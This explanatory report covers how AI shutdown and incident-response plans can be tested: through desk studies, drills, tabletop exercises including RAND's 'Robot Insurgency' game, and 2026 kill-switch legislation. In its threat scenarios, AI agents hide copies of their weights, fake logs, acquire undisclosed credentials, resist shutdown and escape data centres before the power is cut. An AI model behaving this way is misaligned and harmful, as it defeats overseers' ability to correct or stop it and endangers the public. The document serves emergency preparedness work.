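# Rehearsing AI emergency shutdown and incident plans without full-scale tests

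## What an AI emergency plan contains and why it is hard to rehearse

An AI emergency plan is a written procedure for handling a dangerous incident that involves an AI system. It sets out how to detect the incident, who decides what to do, and how to stop the system, confirm that it has stopped, and restore services. Most plans rely on a kill switch, a loose name for any mechanism that quickly stops or restricts an AI system. The term covers both blocking one user's account and cutting the power to a data centre. Some 2026 laws and bills address a duty to have a kill switch.

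AI emergency planning is recent. In September 2025, TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). AI companies are also preparing for worst-case scenarios, as Curi (2026) reported in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

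A written plan is weak evidence that anyone could carry it out. Validation means gathering evidence that the plan would work in a real emergency. The obvious way to do this is a complete rehearsal, but that is mostly infeasible for AI.

### What counts as loss of control

Most of this planning addresses loss of control. In a paper for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

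Misuse differs from loss of control because a person steers the system towards harm, and the system may be doing exactly what that person asked. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early look at the US government's readiness, covers the two in separate scenarios. In its loss-of-control scenario, a company hands much of its AI research to an AI system, which then slips out of the company's control. In the other scenarios, people are responsible, either a foreign actor who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let a thief run it elsewhere) or users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

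Loss of control is nearly the reverse of an ordinary outage, because the system keeps running when its operators want it to stop. Using a kill switch ends the loss of control by causing an outage, which is worth accepting in a real emergency but not in a rehearsal.

Researchers disagree about how severe an incident must be to count as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the competing definitions and proposes three degrees. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control is great damage that they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under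 which regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible.

The definition matters for a plan because it helps determine when the plan begins. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An exercise that opens by telling the players that control is gone therefore skips a question a real team would have to answer first.

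### The five steps and who carries them out

Gruetzemacher divides incident management into detection, verification, response and recovery, much as computer security teams do, and splits response into containing the AI system and then neutralising it. Five simpler steps are enough for checking a plan: detect, decide, act, confirm and restore.

Detection falls mainly to the companies. Their staff and automated monitors watch how people use a model, and the firms that rent out computing power can watch their machines for signs that a model is copying itself. Governments depend heavily on what companies tell them. Wasil and colleagues proposed reducing this dependence with a staffed hotline, regular interviews with employees and government auditors inside the companies. The evidence comes largely from tests before release and from developers' own monitoring, and Somani and colleagues warn that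 a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

Who decides depends on how much the response will cost. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes:

- Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre, and a developer can take them without outside help.
- Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure that others rely on, such as cloud regions or parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, power included, and require the highest political authority.

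At a company, the engineer or executive named in the plan makes the decision. In the United States, a large incident would probably reach the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which the exercises in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) simulated. In Europe, it would reach the Cabinet, the role senior officials played in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

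A company acts by revoking or restricting access to the model. Google did this on a small scale in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Zhang and colleagues note that computing providers can also withdraw the hardware that a runaway system needs to spread. A government orders or coordinates the wider measures, and needs to receive the company's report in time to do so.

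Confirmation is the step planners can most easily leave out. Gruetzemacher argues that if people lift the restrictions before they have neutralised the AI system, they return to roughly where they started. He imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that reads the news and revives the system once the authorities relax. Company engineers would have to look for what the system had hidden, and the officials who imposed the restrictions would have to judge whether to lift them, largely on the engineers' evidence.

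Companies and governments also share the work of restoring service. Companies bring models back, preferably in a limited "safe mode" at first, while governments deal with any disruption the shutdown caused to food, medicine and power supplies.

Some plans do not leave the decision to people at the time. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than anyone can follow. These trip automatically and reset quickly, like the halts that stop stock trading in a crash. He recommends deliberate escalation against an AI system that works to undermine control, with higher authority required for each harsher measure. Engineers can test a small circuit-breaker by tripping it, but escalation needs a different check because it depends on whether frightened people with incomplete information will give the order.

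### The types of exercise

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already has names for the types of exercise. Its exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), separates those in which people discuss a response from those in which they start to carry one out. The programme was still running in 2026, when the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* requested comments on its paperwork. The table follows FEMA's types, adds the desk study, and matches each to the five steps.

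| Type | What people do | Steps it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Desk study | Analysts examine documents, law and engineering data; nobody acts anything out | Gaps on paper in any step |
| Seminar or workshop | Participants learn the plan, or draft it | None; this is preparation |
| Tabletop exercise | The people who would respond talk through an invented crisis and touch no real system | Decide |
| Game | Teams, often competing, make moves under set rules and face the consequences | Decide, against an opponent |
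| Drill | One organisation practises one procedure, such as calling the duty team or revoking a credential | One step at a time, usually detect, act, confirm or restore |
| Functional exercise | Managers and command staff respond in real time, while the movement of people and equipment is usually imaginary | Decide, and the passing of reports and orders |
| Full-scale exercise | All the organisations and systems in the plan act as they would in a real emergency | All five, and the links between them |

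Engineers use two further terms to describe what happens to the machinery. A partial test operates only part of the real emergency mechanism. A live test runs on a system in real use or on one connected to it. The categories overlap. For example, an engineer who revokes a real but unimportant credential is doing both a drill and a partial test.

A tabletop exercise can reveal that two officials each believe the other has the authority to order a shutdown, but it can't show that the shutdown command works. FEMA's training page *Exercise Descriptions* is therefore generous in listing the validation of plans and procedures among a tabletop's uses. Drills are limited to what FEMA's doctrine calls "performance in isolation". They also need a clear procedure to practise, and for loss of control the procedure often has no agreed starting point.

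FEMA's approach is to run a series of increasingly complex exercises over several years. Each ends in an after-action report, a written account of the findings and what should change. The series can lead to a full-scale exercise for floods and fires, but for AI it may have to stop well short of one.

### Why testing one step says little about the plan

Suppose each of the five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The plan succeeds only if all five steps do, so its chance of success is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. It would fail in nearly one emergency in four, even though each step looks dependable. For the whole plan to work 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99% of the time.

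Now suppose the company holds a tabletop exercise after which the decision step never fails. The plan's chance of success rises to 0.95 to the fourth power, about 81%. That figure assumes each of the other four steps works 95% of the time, but discussing the decision provides no evidence about them. If each works only 70% of the time, the plan's chance of success is about 24%, even with a flawless decision.

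The calculation also assumes that the five steps fail independently, which is optimistic here because an AI system that evades monitors, misleads the people deciding and keeps spare copies of itself would make all five less reliable at the same time. A team measures each step's 95% reliability separately, when everything else is healthy and nothing is working against it, and then assumes that the figure will hold in an emergency. If each step's reliability drops to 70%, the plan works about 17% of the time. A shared cause of failure doesn't by itself make the plan less reliable. If all five steps failed together on the same one occasion in twenty, the plan would work 95% of the time rather than 77%.

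Backups have a similar problem. Two shutdown routes that each fail one time in ten should both fail only one time in a hundred, provided their failures are independent. But if both depend on the same administrator's account, and the AI system has taken over that account, the second route provides no extra protection.

The common cause of several control failures can be more ordinary than a hostile AI. The desk study *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examined how controls over an AI system might fail. It used a language model to help generate about 250 scenarios, then condensed these to about 30. In one, the people or software in charge see accurately what the system is doing, but their idea of a threat doesn't cover the harm in question. The researchers traced four unsafe control actions to that gap. A drill would probably miss it too if its designers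 had the same idea of a threat.

### Three obstacles to a full-scale exercise

Only a full-scale exercise tests all the steps together, and the most immediate objection to holding one is the disruption to users. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and workflows around the world. A company could keep the interruption short, but the exercise would then leave out much of what makes restoring service hard. Nobody is going to rehearse a shutdown with the effects Gruetzemacher predicts. He expects severe shocks to supply chains once digital infrastructure has been down for days, and he thinks Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people through medical, food and water supplies.

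A rehearsal can also endanger the system or the public. It operates real machinery, which may not restart cleanly, and it may require staff to switch off protections they would otherwise leave on. For AI, the most convincing test of containment would use a model capable of breaking out, so the test becomes more dangerous as it becomes more realistic. Using a weaker model is safer but provides less evidence that containment would hold against a more capable one.

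The last obstacle is that outsiders may misread the exercise. Customers who find a model gone may assume that something terrible has happened. A rival state may suspect worse, particularly if it already sees advanced AI as a military threat and notices data centres disconnecting while senior officials gather. Its intelligence service would see only the measures and would have to guess their purpose. Gruetzemacher borrows his ladder of escalating measures from nuclear strategy, where each rung also sends a signal to the adversary. He wants the ladder to keep measures proportionate and properly authorised, puts much less emphasis on signalling, and leaves geopolitics out of his framework.

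### What researchers recommend

Most researchers who discuss rehearsing AI emergency plans support it, but they differ over who should rehearse and how realistic the rehearsals should be.

In 2024, when the US government had few plans of this kind, Wasil and colleagues urged it to hold regular emergency drills to make sure its response would work in a real crisis, and to revise its plans based on the results. A year later, Somani and colleagues said AI developers should set clear escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises to check that the protocols work.

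Zhang and colleagues make a more modest recommendation: regular tabletop exercises for companies, computing providers and government agencies. They place these in the recovery phase, where staff replay past incidents and near misses to keep the lessons fresh. This is sensible but limited, because an organisation that rehearses only past events will not have practised for its first serious loss of control. The choice fits their priorities, since they compare their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

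*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, goes further. It calls for operational exercises as well as tabletops, and for response playbooks that are "operationally validated". This is the stronger position, since discussion can't test four of the five steps above. However, the agenda's example scenarios are security incidents, such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training. Practicing these would prepare people fairly well for revoking access, but less well for confirming that a system that hides has stopped.

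Stix and colleagues want emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and "easy-to-enact", but leave a full treatment of such measures outside their scope. People find out whether a plan is easy to enact by trying to enact it. Gruetzemacher's recommendations do not include drills or exercises. He would have developers build internal circuit-breakers and protocols for reporting worrying behaviour, and have governments make society robust enough that leaders dare to order a shutdown. Yet the Class 1 measures in his framework work only if the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and he acknowledges that this premise needs checking.

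The case for exercises still rests largely on experience outside AI. Wasil and colleagues based their case on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, where people have had longer to learn whether rehearsing a plan helps in a real emergency.

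## Shutdown laws and proposals of 2026, and what they say about testing

Laws could require AI companies to test their emergency plans. American politicians proposed several AI shutdown laws in the second half of 2026, but by early December neither Congress nor the California legislature had passed any of them. The proposals give some detail about who could order a shutdown, but much less about whether a company must show, before an emergency, that a shutdown would work.

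### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most complete federal text on shutdown is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) listed the same thresholds and penalties as in July. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will soon control the chamber.

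The bill applies to commercial systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers would therefore have no duty to be able to stop it. Read strictly, the revenue requirement also exempts a new model during its first year on sale, since the company earned nothing from it the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could narrow such gaps.

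Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring each company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Apart from that last measure, the bill contains almost nothing on keeping services running.

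The bill doesn't require a company to demonstrate any of this before an emergency. A company could write a shutdown command, never run it, and tell the department that it has the capability. The Secretary might interpret the word "maintain" as including a duty to test and write that duty into the rules. The Secretary could also use the bill's subpoena power to get the results of any tests a company had run. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

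Verification comes only after an order. The Secretary must determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred before ordering the company to act. The company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then check this confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

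This handles the confirm step well, since officials don't have to take the company's word. But the first outside check of the kill switch would come during the emergency, when a fault would do the most damage.

The bill allows an order to slow or stop an AI system only after an incident has happened. This is narrower than the power described in the sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), which covers a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The difference may be small in practice, because the bill's list of incidents includes warning signs as well as disasters. Ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage would qualify, as would a system hiding its actions from a monitor, interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

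The bill counts an unintended goal as loss of control, a much lower threshold than most researchers use. The definition is vague, but it would give exercise designers a legal threshold to start from. They could also test the bill's reporting deadline, which gives a company 15 days after it becomes aware of an incident. An exercise that ran from an engineer's first suspicion to the Secretary's order would show whether the government learns of an incident in time to respond effectively.

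Some smaller provisions would affect whether companies test their kill switches voluntarily. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, which is a good incentive for honest testing. Unfortunately, because the 30 days start at discovery, a company that never tests faces no deadline for repairs.

The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses. The exclusion lets a company run a realistic shutdown drill without setting off a federal emergency. But if a model sabotaged its own shutdown during that drill, the company would not have to report it, even though it would be strong evidence that the kill switch can fail. The exclusion might also cover the Hugging Face breach, which according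 to Broadband Breakfast began inside an internal test of an unreleased model.

The bill would fine companies more for defying an emergency order than for being unprepared for one. The maximum is $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for breaking the capability or reporting rules. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either maximum fine would exceed that. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could defy an order, pay the maximum fine and keep more than half its revenue. The bill also lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to take a company to court, which is probably the more serious threat to a company that size.

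### California's independently verified kill switch

California is considering a higher standard. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. Among other changes, he told the agency to examine a compulsory kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones), "with the efficacy of the switch verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent organisation.

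A company can show capability with a diagram of its control software, but efficacy is harder to show because it requires evidence that the switch stops a model. The obvious way to get that evidence is to operate the switch. Repeating the check matters because AI companies keep changing their software, staff and suppliers. A switch that worked in spring may not reach machines rented in summer. An independent verifier also has less reason than the company to settle for an easy test.

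Newsom's order requested only advice on whether a law requiring a kill switch, or tests of one, would be feasible and effective. The order itself imposed neither requirement.

The agency's advice, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This summary is looser than Newsom's original request, because an auditor can verify a protocol by reading it and checking that it names a decision-maker and a deputy, without testing the shutdown itself. The recommendations also include independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment,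 which a verifier could reasonably take to include testing shutdown. Whether verifiers have to do so will depend on the law the legislature writes.

It will also depend on having verifiers. California adopted a certification scheme for independent verification organisations only in September, and Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. The recommendations are not law, and Newsom's term ends in January. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, his elected successor has said he will work with the legislature from then to implement them.

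The same post's advice to companies is more concrete than the federal bill or Newsom's announcement. It recommends recording how to disable each high-impact AI system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else stops working. The company should then hold a tabletop exercise, follow it with a live drill where feasible, and keep the results, including the failures. Legislators could turn this into a statutory duty without much rewriting, but "where feasible" would be hard to define for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

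### Exercises in the SAFE AI Act, Europe and China

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan federal proposal, also includes emergency powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of the bill on 19 November. It promised authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" but did not mention exercises. By 4 December the sponsors had a discussion draft, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rated above two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before deployment, and they could in principle test the shutdown mechanism too. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, while most other measures would wait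 18 months. For more than a year, the Secretary might therefore be able to order a shutdown using a mechanism that no government evaluator had tested.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year. Its safety chapter deals mainly with assessing risks, securing models and reporting serious incidents. Signatories should be prepared to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks prove unacceptable, but the code focuses much less on rehearsing the restriction or withdrawal than on how to decide on it.

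China treats AI incidents as part of its wider emergency management. The TC260 guidelines of September 2025 are guidance for companies rather than law, and regular tabletop exercises are only a recommendation by Zhang and colleagues. However, China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to draw up emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents and practise them regularly. An AI company covered by that law would have to rehearse its response to an intruder. This would give its staff practice in raising the alarm and revoking credentials, but it would not test whether they could stop their own model.

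### A desk study of cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, examines whether US authorities could cut the electricity to a data centre in an emergency. People who doubt that rogue AI is a serious problem often take this measure for granted. The paper is a good example of validation by desk study, because it compares the measure with the law, equipment and institutions it would depend on. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough.

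The study is deliberately limited to moderately dangerous systems running on hardware that investigators can identify. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. An agent that could move to almost any device would be gone before the power went off. The study also concerns the sites where companies run models for users. These are harder to find than training sites because running a model takes far less computing power, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous.

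Colgan and colleagues arrange responses on a six-rung ladder, with cutting the power last because it is the most costly and least precise. The first three columns of the table below summarize their ladder, and the last column adds a physical test for each rung.

| Rung and who acts | Response | How it can fail | What a physical test could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer or the firm deploying the model | Detect and monitor | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Whether staff notice a planted warning sign |
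| 2. Developer or cloud provider | Disconnect the system from the network and revoke its credentials | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about | Whether staff find a hidden credential and can disable it everywhere |
| 3. Developer | Shut down the model | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control | Whether the command stops every copy the developer does control |
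| 4. Data centre operator | Shut down the facility | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Whether the operator answers at night, and how long the shutdown takes |
| 5. Network providers, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Disconnect the facility from the internet under compulsion | Officials miss one network path, or lack a suitable legal power | Whether any traffic still gets out |
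| 6. Utility, grid operator or government | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad | How long the backup lasts, and whether staff can stop it |

There is already some evidence of weakness on the lowest rungs. Colgan and colleagues point to signs that agents in tests can get around monitoring, and to agents that have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

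Officials would consider cutting the power only after the earlier responses had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why they might fail. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to act. The AI system might have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable AI system could cause all of these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so they would tend to happen together, which is also why testing the five steps separately is misleading.

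The study describes an imaginary incident. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke, and it extracts payments that it labels as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring doesn't detect the activity because the agent supplies it with false logs. The developer can't help because its licence gave it no operational control over the adapted agent or the machines running it.

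The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about this incident. The mid-sized firm would probably fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. The developer might well exceed it, but its kill switch would not stop a model that another company runs. The Secretary could send emergency orders only to companies that the bill covers, which would usually exclude the data centre's landlord, the network providers and the utility, who control the last three rungs of the ladder. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals more broadly for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

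Disconnecting the data centre from the internet would be difficult even with a suitable law, because officials would have to reach every company that carries its traffic. If ten companies each had an independent 95% chance of complying in time, the chance that all ten would comply in time would be only about 60%. A single open path might be enough for the agent to keep working or copy itself elsewhere.

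### Backup power and the missing legal authority

Data centres have far fewer power lines than network paths to cut, but they also have backup power to keep them running if they lose the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supplies. This is strong evidence that disconnecting the grid could fail to stop an AI system. Officials would also need someone, most likely the data centre's operator, to turn off the backup. An operator willing to do that could shut down the computers directly, so officials would hardly need to disconnect the grid.

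Existing emergency powers over electricity don't fill the gap, because they exist to protect the grid and its customers. In October 2026, for example, a US emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to their backup supplies if necessary to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Such an order takes a data centre off the grid but leaves its computers running, so officials can't use it to stop an AI system.

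The main obstacle is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). The people who wrote the rules for the US power grid did not foresee a need to disconnect an industrial customer urgently because of what it was doing, or imagine that software in one building could harm people thousands of miles away within hours. Officials might eventually get a court order under existing law, but the AI agent could copy itself to another site in the meantime.

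Cutting the power therefore works only if the agent loses power before it can establish itself somewhere else. This requires *D* + *O* + *B* to be less than *C*, where *D* is the time it takes to detect the agent and locate its hardware, *O* is the time to obtain and carry out an order, *B* is the time the backup power lasts, and *C* is the time the agent needs to establish itself elsewhere, counting from the moment it slips out of control.

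Suppose, as an invented example, that detection takes one day, getthe order takes three and backup power lasts two. The agent then has six days to escape. A new law that cut the wait for an order to three hours would still leave it more than three days, so legal reform alone might not be enough. A government that wanted a dependable power cut would also need faster detection and a way to turn off the backup.

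### Matching an incident to a shutdown mechanism

Cutting the power to a whole building is one of many possible kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a short guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes options at each level of the technology, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, which may not be the company that developed the AI system. Measures at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything it houses.

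The right response depends on the incident. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the customer's address or restrict access to the model. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its operator noticing, stopping it may take several broader measures and much more coordination. Practicing the suspension of one customer is therefore poor evidence that a company could deal with an escaped agent.

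Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions that officials may have to answer before ordering a shutdown:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will stop it?
- Who owns that mechanism, and how can officials contact them?
- How will anyone evaluate and verify the result?

These questions are a useful test of the Brown study's imaginary incident. The source is a set of rented machines in a shared data centre, but the false logs make it hard to find. The least disruptive measure that would work is probably to switch off only those machines, sparing the landlord's other customers. The landlord controls the building's power and network connections, so officials would need the name and number of someone there who could act at once. They would have to verify the result with outside evidence, such as network traffic or the experience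 of the hacked organisations, because the agent has corrupted the firm's own records.

An analyst could answer the question about ownership in advance by listing data centres and the people responsible for them. Testing the list takes a drill, which could be as simple as phoning the people on it on a Sunday night. Officials can't know the source of an incident until it happens, but investigators can practise finding one from a set of misleading logs.

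### What only a physical test would reveal

Desk studies are better at showing that a plan would fail than that it would work. A plan that relies on an immediate disconnection has a serious gap if no official has the power to order one, and a lawyer can find that gap without interrupting anyone's service. Desk studies can also identify a company that falls outside a law, a licence that leaves the developer without control, or a measure that no one is clearly responsible for. They are inexpensive, and a rival state is unlikely to mistake them for preparations for war.

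A physical test could easily have missed the Brown study's main finding. Suppose a utility and a data centre agreed to a trial disconnection, and the engineers stopped every machine within minutes. The plan might seem to work, but the trial would provide no evidence about whether the government could compel a company that refused, because both companies had taken part willingly.

Documents are much weaker evidence about equipment. An operator's records may list its generators and the size of its fuel tanks, but how long the site keeps running also depends on how hard the computers are working, whether every generator starts and whether fuel deliveries continue. The two events that Colgan and colleagues cite show that backup power can keep a data centre running, but not how long it would last at another site or how quickly staff there could turn it off on purpose. An operator could learn some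 of this from a partial test, by cutting the main power to one room of servers with no customers' work on them and timing how long staff take to stop the backup as well.

Physical tests can also reveal things that nobody wrote down. A desk study of credentials starts from the company's list, but the danger in the imaginary incident comes from credentials missing from that list. If a tester plants a harmless account and the security team fails to find it, the company learns that its list is incomplete. Similarly, a developer that runs its shutdown command on a spare copy of a model may discover a forgotten server that doesn't respond to it. Neither test covers copies on other people's machines, which the developer has no authority to search.

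The study's legal conclusions are also predictions about how people would behave. In a real emergency, a utility manager might disconnect the site first and argue about liability later, or a judge might sign an order within an hour. Officials might instead spend days debating whose job it was. The moderate danger in the study's scenario makes hesitation more likely, since nobody could be sure that breaking the rules was justified. Asking these people to make the decision in an exercise might show how they would behave, which a closer reading of the rules won't.

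## RAND's tabletop exercises with senior officials

RAND has been presenting officials and analysts with decisions like these since at least spring 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that it has run hundreds of simulations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that could do any intellectual task as well as a person. RAND calls the sessions both simulations and games, but they are tabletop exercises as FEMA defines the term.

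The exercises are cheap and have exposed serious gaps in what governments could do about a dangerous AI system. They provide much weaker evidence that a particular plan would work, partly because the players have had few plans to test.

### How a "Day After" exercise runs

RAND developed these exercises for nuclear crises. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe four series run for the US Air Force with more than 200 participants. Teams of six to twelve people acted as advisers to the president. They started on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear status quo, then moved to "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back to "the day before", set months or years earlier, to consider which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the harm. At each step they wrote the president a decision memo.

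The researchers considered a two-sided game, in which a second team would play the new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might have unfolded differently, making the teams' choices hard to compare, and because running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the players. Using a scripted opponent instead was sensible for a survey of opinion in Washington. It is a bigger drawback when rehearsing an AI shutdown, because a scripted opponent can't react to what the players decide, and the hardest part of stopping a capable AI system may be dealing with how it reacts.

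The AI version keeps the main idea but is much shorter. Smith and colleagues describe a two-hour session that runs roughly as follows:

1. RAND invites ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, who don't have to prepare.
2. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and opens a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior US officials who advise the president on national security. Each player represents one member's interests and responsibilities, without having to imitate anyone who has held the post.
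3. An expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.
4. The players work out what the crisis means, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drafted, and recommend one to the president.
5. A second briefing moves the story on, usually for the worse, and the players decide again.
6. The players look back at their first decision. In some sessions they also discuss what might have prevented the crisis.

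Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several sessions to identify the questions the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks somebody should write. The notetakers also record needs that the discussion implied but no player stated, so the findings are partly the analysts' interpretation. The after-action report is organised by theme and doesn't set out what each group finally recommended, which the old decision memos would have recorded more clearly.

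In a two-hour exercise with twelve participants, each person could speak for ten minutes at most, even if the briefings took no time. RAND chose the short format so that it could repeat a scenario with many different people, which matters when nobody knows who has the relevant experience.

### Robot Insurgency and the missing off switch

RAND ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results that October. Fifty people took part, for a combined playing time of about a hundred hours.

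In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck machines that computers control, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. The players don't know who is responsible. In all four sessions they tried to work it out, because the answer would determine their response:

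- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks before the agent spread.

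The players thought they couldn't prepare to confront China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had spent the week mobilising against China would now have to ask it for help. Slow attribution causes this problem, and a study of shutdown technology would probably miss it.

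The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in a tabletop exercise can choose options that wouldn't be available in a real incident. For example, the Brown University desk study found that officials might have no legal power to order the isolation of a data centre.

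The players were more sceptical about a wider shutdown. All four groups wanted to turn off the machines that posed the greatest danger, but they couldn't establish which machines those were or whether the government could coordinate the shutdown. They also wanted to take the most vulnerable infrastructure offline before the attackers reached it. They had no list of what to disconnect, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors, which are categories of industry too broad to identify a particular pump or substation. They also couldn't estimate the social and economic damage that their emergency measures would cause.

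The players thought the US government was poor at shutting down such systems and would need help from the companies that make, sell and operate them. Many of the robots might come from abroad, so the arrangements would have to include foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, in case an attacker had compromised the software. Two groups discussed the security and civil rights problems of putting switches in so many networked products. An attacker who gained control of the switches could cause a good deal of damage.

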